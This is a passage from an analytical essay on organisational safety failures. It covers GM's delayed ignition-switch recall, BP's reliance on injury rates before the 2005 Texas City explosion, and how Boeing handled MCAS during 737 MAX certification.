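GM's rules now called for a series of meetings ending with three vice-presidents who could order a recall. In 2005, when staff thought the stalling was harmless, they promptly took it to the first of these meetings. In 2012, when they knew it could kill, they discussed it "offline" for well over a year. Before NHTSA or the public heard about the defect, they wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why only older cars were affected. The case entered the formal process in November 2013, after 804 days of investigation. That same week, GM told NHTSA that it made recall decisions an average of 13 days after a case entered the process, but this decision took nearly three months. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014),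 nobody immediately told the recall committee about the deaths.

Valukas concluded that everyone had responsibility for fixing the problem and nobody took it. Each group could point to another that was still studying it. The sociologist Martha Crowley, in *What sociology can tell us about the G.M. scandal* (2014), thinks fear mattered more than organisational structure. She argues that insecure jobs and short-term bonuses teach employees to keep problems from their superiors. Her direct evidence from GM is one factory worker's account in an earlier book, which supports her explanation but doesn't show that it applied to the engineers in the ignition switch case.

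According to the GM safety director's own notes of a July 2013 meeting, NHTSA officials worried that the company concentrated on proving that an issue was not a safety defect. GM had put the burden of proof on those who thought a car was dangerous, as had happened at Thiokol, but at GM it stayed there for years.

### Settlements and words to avoid

GM's lawyers were unusually well placed to see the problem because they received claims from all over the country. But a lawyer's job in handling a claim is to decide what it is worth, and the claim can be closed without anyone repairing the other cars. In early 2011 a GM engineer told the legal staff that an ignition "anomaly" had disabled the airbags in a fatal Tennessee crash. That raised the prospect of punitive damages, and GM settled three months later. In 2013 its outside lawyers warned that the Melton family could argue compellingly that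 GM had known of the defect for nine years and done essentially nothing. GM paid $5 million to settle. Such settlements are usually confidential, which can prevent other families from learning what one family has discovered.

The Melton lawsuit also delayed GM's own investigation. The company hired its switch expert through the litigation, and the investigator understood that he should wait until the expert had finished. When a newly hired lawyer asked in July 2012 why GM had not recalled the Cobalt, colleagues said the engineers were working on it. GM's senior safety lawyer did not tell the general counsel about the problem until February 2014, according to Claims Journal's *Plaintiff Lawyers Review GM Report Looking to Bolster Negligence Suits* (2014). Without a lawsuit, though, GM might have taken even longer to discover the second plunger.

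GM had already learned that written records could be expensive in court. In 1973, GM engineer Edward Ivey estimated what deaths in fuel fires cost the company, valuing each life at $200,000, the figure Ford's Pinto memo used. Jennings and Trautman recount that a GM lawyer who found the document in 1981 thought it might be among the most damaging the company could ever have to produce in court. It became central to later trials. In one, in 1999, a jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the courts cut to about $1.2 billion.

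In training slides from January 2008, attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM told engineers to imagine their words in a newspaper. The slides listed words to avoid in reports and presentations, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "serious", "problem" and "Challenger". Engineers were supposed to call a problem an "issue, condition, matter" and to say that a defective part "does not perform to design". According to another slide, 34% of safety comments by drivers of company cars contained inappropriate language, such as "This is a safety and security issue".

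Some of the slides' advice is good. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful to an engineer than "terrifying". But the law requires a recall when a vehicle has a safety-related defect, and the slides discouraged engineers from writing "safety" or "defect". A reader of their reports would have to work out that a "condition" might require a recall. The slides came three years after GM first called the stalling a convenience problem, so they cannot have caused that mistake, though they may have made it harder to correct. Given the slides, the lack of a memo weighing lives against money is weak evidence that nobody at GM made that comparison.

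### Delay, deaths and penalties

The recall came more than nine years after the first engineering inquiry and about 20 months after some GM staff knew that the switch was disabling airbags. It began with 619,122 cars and grew within two months to 2,190,934 in the United States.

The death toll depends on the definition of the defect. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by 2015. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* gives at least 169 deaths. GM counted only crashes in which the switch might have stopped a front airbag from inflating. Melton's death would not count under that definition, because her family argued that the loss of power steering had caused the crash. The belief that stalling alone was not a safety matter therefore still affected the count after the recall.

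NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum. GM had estimated that replacing the switches would cost $37.7 million, according to company slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), so the fine alone gave the company little financial reason to report the defect. But GM also forfeited $900 million to the government and set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits. Fifteen employees lost their jobs. Prosecutors had charged none of them by the time of the 2015 agreement, and Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect.

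### Was there a cover-up?

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost, Automotive World reported. Critics had reason to question the inquiry's independence, because Jenner & Block was already GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014) and Valukas later signed the agreement with prosecutors as one of GM's attorneys. Jennings and Trautman argue that lawyers hired by a company facing lawsuits do not report that its employees explicitly traded safety for money.

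The Center for Auto Safety called the report "an elaborate whitewash". Its strongest objection is that designs for both a short and a long plunger existed in 2001, but the inquiry, despite more than 230 interviews and 41 million documents, never established who chose the short one. That leaves a large gap in any finding about motives. The group also complained that Valukas had set aside 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models, but a claim alone does not show that the switch was at fault.

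The report was critical of GM, and prosecutors praised the company's internal investigation as "swift and robust", but the facts GM admitted in 2015 go well beyond incompetence. Staff who knew of a deadly defect took steps to keep it outside the normal recall process, and some gave NHTSA misleading accounts of how promptly GM acted. Meanwhile, dealers kept selling used cars that had the defective switch, with GM's assurance that the cars' ignition systems and keys met safety standards. GM made these admissions to avoid prosecution, so the wording was negotiated, but the company had little reason to admit more than it had to.

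Valukas's explanation therefore works best for the years before 2012, when most of the engineers seem to have believed, as they wrote, that the defect was an inconvenience. Even then, GM left out the word "stall" to keep the regulator from looking. After spring 2012, the people handling the recall knew of the danger and delayed telling anyone outside the company.

It is less clear how far up the company that knowledge went. Barra testified that she did not know how serious the problem was until 31 January 2014, and Valukas agreed. E-mails that came out later showed that GM had ordered a large batch of parts before the recall. *Newly Revealed Documents Linked To GM Ignition Recall Contradict Valukas Report*, published by The Truth About Cars, treated them as evidence against his account. The e-mails show that someone was preparing for a recall, but that person need not have been Barra. Diana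 DeGette, the senior Democrat at the June 2014 hearing, said it was alarming enough if GM's top executives had not known about a defect that killed more than a dozen people.

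## BP's Texas City refinery, 2005: the wrong safety measure

GM's top executives may not have known of the danger, but senior managers at the oil company BP heard repeatedly from 2002 onwards that their refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was in a dangerous state. They trusted the rate of injuries to workers, which seemed to show that safety was improving. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

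### An overfilled tower

That morning, operators were restarting a unit that made petrol components, after a month of maintenance. The unit's 170-foot tower separated light liquids from heavy ones. For more than three hours, the operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower and let none out, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the accident. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. Managers knew before the restart that the level instrument was faulty. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired.

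The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open the relief valves below. The valves led to a drum with a tall vent stack, a 1950s design that released fuel straight into the air instead of burning it off in a flare. Fuel shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

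### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping fuel, chemicals and pressure inside the equipment through sound design, inspections and working alarms. BP judged both mainly by injury rates, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). BP set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. It is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

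BP's main safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses, excluding the most trivial, per 100 full-time workers per year. Nearly all recordable injuries come from everyday hazards, so a refinery can lower the rate with seat belts and better ladders while its pipes corrode. A corroded pipe doesn't affect the rate until it bursts and hurts someone. Even a death hardly changed the rate, because BP counted it the same as any other recordable injury. At a site with 1,800 employees, one death would raise the rate by about 0.06.

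In *Risky Rewards*, a study of bonuses in hazardous industries, Hopkins and Maslen point out that no airline would judge the safety of its aircraft by how often its staff get hurt. They think many BP managers either did not know the difference between the two kinds of safety or assumed that attention to one would take care of the other.

### Good figures from a decaying plant

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that their injury rate was the "best ever". In March of that year a pipe had ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor had fallen to his death. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers.

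Other figures, which the Chemical Safety Board and the Baker Panel collected, were mostly getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 | Part of the site's bonus in 2003–04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injuries | "Excellent" record, by BP's own assessment | "Best ever" rate | Yes |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 | No |
| Process safety tasks completed | 95% | 79% | No |
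| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 | No |

The number of leaks would have been the clearest warning. The drop in overdue inspections shows that a process safety figure can also be falsely reassuring, although the refinery did not count every type of equipment every year.

The vent stack of the unit that exploded had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument. In what looks like normalization of deviance, operators did not report these high levels, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

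Bad news was also left out of reports as they moved up the company. Staff combined the refineries' safety reports before they reached London. The 2004 summary for BP's chief executive, John Browne, described "real advancements" in safety and omitted the three accidents at Texas City and the deaths.

### A decade of budget cuts

BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Amoco had already cut the refinery's maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Browne then told the merged company to cut its cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to cut that much. Texas City came close to the target, partly by cutting inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

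In 2002 a new site director found the equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study, which executives in London also saw, counted more than 80 releases of oil or gas in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". BP's vice-president for refining suggested a follow-up study, which traced the problems to the fall in maintenance spending. That October the vice-president wrote that refining was in financial "crisis mode", and a manager at Texas City told supervisors to stop booking new training courses.

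BP ordered another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and won back less than half of it. Texas City had made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

### The staff survey and its readers

In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a safety survey from a consultancy, the Telos Group, and asked for the "brutal facts". Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. It found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and wrote that meeting production and budget targets "gets recognized and rewarded before anything else". Employees said dangerous conditions persisted after they reported them, because "the unit cannot come down now". Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions.

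The refinery's leaders received the findings in January 2005 and accepted them. In February they presented the main points to two BP vice-presidents, including the one in charge of refining worldwide. The site's safety plan, dated 15 March, included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the manager summarised the findings for all the supervisors and added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

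BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This account is the most direct evidence that the wrong measure affected a decision. It is also a convenient explanation, since trusting a bad statistic is less embarrassing than ignoring a warning.

The warnings led to some action, but most of it concerned how workers behaved. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which staff watched one another work. They logged 48,000 observations that year, but the programme did not usually cover process safety. Managers also introduced a policy of punishing deliberate rule-breaking. Such a policy can discourage reporting, and according to the same safety plan, staff were "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

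### What the bonuses rewarded

Half of the site's bonus depended on cost and 10% on safety, and in 2003–04 the only safety measure used for the bonus was the recordable injury rate. Managers' personal contracts usually gave health, safety and environmental targets less than 20% of the weight, and none concerned process safety. After the year with three deaths, the vice-president for refining raised the site's bonus scores, and the refinery's manager thanked supervisors for the safety work that had prompted the increase.

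Hopkins and Maslen argue that, under such a scheme, managers could rationally neglect major hazards. A manager who cuts maintenance improves this year's profit, but the extra risk may not cause an accident for many years, and by then the manager has usually moved on. Texas City had nine plant managers in about eight years before the explosion. The Telos consultants had noticed the same incentive, writing that the consequences of putting off maintenance might come "on someone else's watch".

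Some evidence suggests that the bonus changed what people did. Until 2003 it also depended on completing process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an incident. The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP dropped this measure. Budgets and managers were also changing in those years, so the change to the bonus may not have been the only reason for the decline.

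Replacing the injury rate with a perfect measure of process safety might not have helped much, because at the same weight it would still have counted for a fifth as much as cost. Hopkins and Maslen find the same imbalance across hazardous industries and say it is often overwhelming for the most senior leaders. One remedy they examine is holding back part of a bonus for several years, so that a manager who has moved on can still lose money for a decision that turns out badly.

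### Cost cuts or mismanagement?

In its final investigation report, in December 2005, BP stood by its earlier claim that personnel failures had played a major role, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The investigators also listed underlying causes in the way BP ran the site, as Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reported. BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors and put the refinery's manager on paid leave. Browne's bonus for 2005 was 40% smaller than the year before, although BP had just had its best financial year.

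The Chemical Safety Board put much more of the blame on senior management and concluded that "cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressures" from BP's executives had weakened process safety. The Baker Panel was more cautious. It did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to cut costs, though it found that BP had not always provided adequate resources. BP had asked the panel not to assign blame, which may explain some of the difference.

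*The greedy exec trap*, a blog post on accident investigation, objects in general to explanations based on cost-cutting, because people who have found a greedy executive stop looking for other causes. It quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook, who thought that repeated reorganisations at Texas City had left people unsure who was responsible for safety. Cook also discussed production pressure, so reorganisation was not his whole explanation. The Telos consultants said they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time. But some of the reorganisation was done to save money, as when BP broke up Amoco's central process safety group after the merger, which reduced costs and left process safety staff with less influence.

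Earlier cuts may have made the Texas City refinery look wasteful and helped to justify new ones. The refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its spending rose by a third in 2003–04. This could mean that BP was managing the money badly, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which one would expect after ten years of neglect. BP's managers compared the site with its competitors, saw that it was expensive, and set a target of cutting maintenance by 25%.

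BP also owned the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state, which was in much better condition. It had no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004. In the Baker Panel's survey, 83% of its employees agreed that short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety, compared with 56% at Texas City. This suggests that local management matters a great deal. But Cherry Point is smaller and simpler, and BP bought it only in 2000, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to money.

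Cost cuts are a good explanation for the state of the equipment. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent to a flare, and the company chose a cheaper option. But cost cuts are a poor explanation for why the trailers were full of people on the afternoon of the explosion. BP's own rules required managers to clear non-essential people from the area before a start-up. The managers skipped this step, which would have cost almost nothing and might have saved everyone who died.

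### Better indicators, and whether they work

The Baker Panel asked BP to work with the rest of the industry to develop two kinds of process safety indicators. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as leaks. Leading indicators show whether safeguards are in place, for example whether inspections are up to date. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard with four tiers of indicators. The top two count leaks and other releases by severity, the third counts occasions when a safety system activated or nearly did, and the fourth covers routine work such as inspections and training.

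BP was slow to make major changes to its bonuses. In 2010 its blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and Hopkins and Maslen think its incentives had again drawn attention to personal safety. Until that autumn, safety made up 15% of the company's bonus and operational or financial targets made up 70%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Reward behaviours, not outcomes*. BP then made safety the only criterion for bonuses for the last three months of the year. By 2012 safety made up 30% of its top executives' bonuses, the highest share Hopkins and Maslen had seen, and the safety measures covered leaks and spills as well as injuries.

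Safety bonuses can also backfire. In interviews reported by the health and safety magazine SHP (2022), senior leaders at 26 of 27 companies in high-hazard industries described harm from rewarding safety performance, especially under-reporting. About 85% of the oil and gas companies linked bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20% in aviation and nuclear power. A large leak is harder to hide than a sprained wrist, but someone still has to decide whether a small leak is big enough to count.

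It is harder to show that the new indicators prevent explosions. A refinery can go decades without a major accident whether its indicators are good or bad, so a proper test would need many plants over many years. The cases that seem to support the indicators were picked out after the accidents. Leaks at Texas City rose by half in the two years before the explosion. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99 leaks in 2005, while none of BP's other three American refineries outside Texas City had more than 17. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City. But Toledo's high leak count came 17 years before the fire, which is too early to count as much of a prediction.

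## Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2019: what was not tested, not written down and not passed on

BP's managers misjudged a refinery that was decades old, but Boeing's trouble started while the 737 MAX was still being designed. A promise to customers began to influence which equipment the plane would have, how Boeing described it to the regulator and what pilots could read about it.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the plane's nose down. Before the first crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know the software existed. Much of the evidence about Boeing's part in the crashes comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of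 the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Committee staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews for the report.

### The promise that pilots would need no simulator

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that customers had trouble seeing the point of new engines on an old plane, and that Boeing would probably design a new small airliner instead. Then, in spring 2011, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, telephoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes.

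In August 2011 Boeing announced the 737 MAX, a version of its 1960s airliner with new, larger engines. That year an industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion. Boeing was also reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on every 787, its other main airliner, and needed a plane that would make money.

Airlines benefit from a modified plane because pilots of the older model only have to learn what has changed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the required training on a scale from A, which can consist of reading printed material, to E. Boeing wanted level B, which means lessons on a computer and no simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that level B was a "design objective", so Boeing had settled how much training the plane should need before anyone had flown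 it.

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that set a financial penalty for missing this objective. If the FAA required simulator training, Boeing would have to discount each MAX it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million. Southwest eventually had 200 planes on order and options on another 191, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. But Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12–15 million on each MAX, so the minimum discount would have cost it less than a tenth of its profit on those planes.

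But Boeing had made the same promise to other airlines. In July 2014 it announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA was still questioning this, and did not provisionally agree to level B training until August 2016. Some customers had no access to suitable simulators, and Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned in 2015 that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for them.

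### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions, this tended to make the nose pitch up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this.

An aircraft's wings stall, or lose lift, if they meet the air at too steep an angle. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle, called the angle of attack. When MCAS received too high a reading, it pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

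MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors. If that sensor failed and wrongly showed a steep angle, the software would push the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS would then receive the same false reading and push it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack). Boeing left MCAS reliant on a single sensor. Three months later, it gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, because the plane did not otherwise meet the FAA's stall requirements. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of sensor and software failures after this change.

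Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved this change. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, who did not report to him. As he put it, "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

In June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot during a test flight. One engineer raised concerns about what false sensor readings might do, and Boeing's test pilots discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety," except that the pilot could fight MCAS and eventually find the stabiliser badly out of position. That is close to what happened in both crashes. Like the GM engineers who discussed stalling cars, the colleague described the hazard fairly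 accurately but did not call it a safety problem.

*Repentance as Rebuke* (Dekker, Layson and Woods, 2022) explains that early, narrow tests led Boeing to rate an MCAS failure as only "hazardous", so the rules called for little or no further testing. Boeing kept that rating when it later made MCAS stronger.

### Keeping MCAS small on paper

By May 2013, Boeing had recognised that adding MCAS might make level B training harder to get. In June, employees agreed to get around this by describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. According to the minutes, emphasising that MCAS was a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

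On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but its officials were relying on an out-of-date description of MCAS. They did not learn about the change until after the Lion Air crash.

This looks like deliberate timing, but the committee could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two events. If nobody did, this was structural secrecy, because one part of Boeing had changed the system while the part that dealt with the regulator kept describing the old one.

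Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, whose job included getting approval for the training, made the request to the FAA. When colleagues discussed simulator training in March 2017, he wrote, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." That summer he talked an airline out of giving its pilots simulator training, and in December he told a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." Few Boeing documents link money and training so openly. But Forkner was writing about the cost of training he considered unnecessary, and the message does not show that he thought pilots would be unsafe without it.

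Boeing continued to play down MCAS after the first crash. In a bulletin on 6 November 2018, it told pilots what to do if a false sensor reading moved the stabiliser, but did not name MCAS. The FAA mentioned MCAS in a draft of its own emergency directive but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still "valid", and suggested that pilots needed only level A training on it.

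### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing's argument that MCAS was safe depended on pilots noticing and correcting the problem if the software went wrong. FAA guidance assumes that pilots can respond to such a problem within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic".

This exercise involved one pilot, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, so it is weak evidence of how long an average crew would take. But a test pilot working on MCAS knew that it existed, while an airline crew would not and would probably have several other alarms to deal with at the same time. The obvious next step was to repeat the exercise with ordinary crews and realistic alarms. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that before certification it had not used the simulator to evaluate how a combination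 of failures leading to unwanted MCAS activation would affect pilots.

Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. Yet Teal told the committee's staff that he did not know about the result when he approved the stronger software, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said it had no obligation to do so.

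The Lion Air plane's flight the day before the crash shows how valuable this information could be. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor. It gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain wrote down the warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches, so the next morning's crew did not know how their colleagues had saved the plane.

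### The alert that did not work and the equipment Boeing refused

The 737 MAX had an alert that was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80% of the planes, because the software mistakenly made it work only on planes with a display that airlines could buy as an option. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the mistake.

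Boeing discovered the problem with the alert in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, when a new version of the plane was due. Staff drafted a notice to the airlines, and the software supplier thought Boeing had sent it, but Boeing never did. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 planes with the defect.

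The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety, but it might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the bad sensor after the previous day's flight. Boeing waited because it was administratively convenient, which was a weak reason to let airlines rely on a false manual for more than a year.

Boeing also rejected equipment that might have helped. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which the 787 already had. It calculates the plane's speed by computer, giving pilots a check on the measured speed. Managers refused because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. So the training promise made improvements less attractive if pilots would need to learn how to use them.

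In the same year Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX from having a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first. Such systems have been common in newly designed airliners since 1982. The FAA accepted that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. Both crews later faced a confusing set of warnings. A better system might have helped, though nobody can be sure it would have saved either plane.

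### The countdown clock and the Renton factory

The managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and said it counted down to the first time the factory powered up a plane and to the first flight. He recalled that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras. After the first flight, in 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

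Many large projects have a clock or a bonus like this, and neither shows that anyone skipped a test. Boeing's cost-cutting is stronger evidence. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the plane's electronics regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The committee does not link these hours to MCAS, so a fuller test programme might still have missed the fault.

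Later the pressure moved to the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the planes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. He added that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane.

Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson says he told Campbell that the military would halt production if it had safety problems like these, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired employees to keep the lines moving. The Lion Air plane crashed about three months after the meeting.

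Pierson was worried about how Boeing built the planes, but the committee attributes the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane came from a Florida repair firm that had rebuilt it, not from Renton. Pierson's warning is therefore better evidence of how Boeing treated bad news than of what caused the crashes.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An independent inspector might have found many of these problems, but under delegated certification Boeing did much of the inspecting itself. The employees who do this work, called authorised representatives, are supposed to represent the FAA's interests although Boeing pays them.

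The system has practical advantages. The people who design a plane usually understand it better than any official, and an agency with limited staff cannot examine every part. But it works only if the representatives tell the FAA what it needs to know. The committee documented four occasions in the MAX programme when they did not:

| What representatives knew | What they did |
|---|---|
| In 2013, that Boeing planned not to emphasise MCAS as a new function | One agreed to the plan |
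| That a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in 2012 | At least four knew; the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA |
| In 2016, that false sensor readings and repeated activation might be dangerous | One raised it with colleagues, who discounted it, but did not tell the FAA |
| In 2017, that the sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most planes | One agreed to postpone the repair and did not tell the FAA |

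The committee accepts that some of this did not break any rules. That makes it more worrying, because a representative could follow every requirement and still leave the FAA uninformed.

In 2016, while certification of the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

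The first figure does not show that anyone approved an unsafe design. People may feel undue pressure and resist it, and those who had experienced it may have been more likely to answer. The second figure is more serious for safety knowledge. If more than a quarter of these employees worry about reporting undue pressure, neither Boeing nor the FAA can learn much from a low number of complaints.

FAA employees had similar doubts about the agency. In a draft survey from February 2020, 49% of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the FAA delegated too much to industry. Several officials also described managers overruling the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, including once over lightning protection on the 787. An authorised representative who brought a concern to the FAA could not be sure of its support.

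### The estimate of fifteen more crashes

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths.

They included the estimate in a presentation for the board that reviews corrective action, so it reached some of the people involved in the decision. It is not clear how much further it went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details. He also could not recall talking to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes, although e-mails show that he and a Boeing vice-president had planned a call about Lion Air in January 2019. The committee could not establish whether the call took place.

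The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate of 15 crashes. If the fleet flew for 30 years, that would mean an average of one crash every two years, an extraordinary rate for a single known fault in a modern airliner. Officials who expected a repair within months may have thought that a second crash before then was unlikely, because crashes would be less frequent at first, while there were not many planes.

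Throughout this period the FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. As at Thiokol, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to stop flying. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Did Boeing follow the rules?

Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the House report, and phrases such as "culture of concealment" are their interpretation. Politicians who want stronger regulation have a reason to present a company as secretive and its regulator as weak. But the main facts come from Boeing documents and from interviews, many of which the committee published. The staff also acknowledged several points in Boeing's favour, including that it did not have to disclose the ten-second result.

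Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that certification complied with the rules. In a draft review from February 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing found no violations and nothing that required corrective action, though it questioned assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The review gave the FAA its first complete picture of how MCAS worked. The committee replied that if a plane that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. That is a good argument about the rules, but it concedes much of Boeing's legal case. The alert was an exception to this compliance, because the FAA's acting head said in 2019 that every MAX had to have a working one once the alert was part of the approved design.

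Others have blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair turned out to show a different plane. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs and false records. Bad maintenance may explain why a sensor failed, but it does not explain why a single failed sensor could bring down the plane. Critics have also questioned the pilots' skill, though both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that designers should not leave traps for them.

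### Would moral courage have helped?

*The Boeing 737 MAX* (Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, 2020) comes close to saying that if so many people at Boeing knew part of the truth, they should have been braver. It calls for large organisations to give engineers a stronger voice, professional societies to do more about ethics, and engineering courses to pay more attention to moral courage.

Dekker and colleagues object that if engineers need courage to do their jobs, the system has already failed. Their main example is the most experienced safety engineer in the FAA's Seattle office, who publicly criticised the agency in 2021. He should have been among the specialists who assessed MCAS, but he was not involved with it until after the first crash, so he could not have objected to it earlier, however courageous he was.

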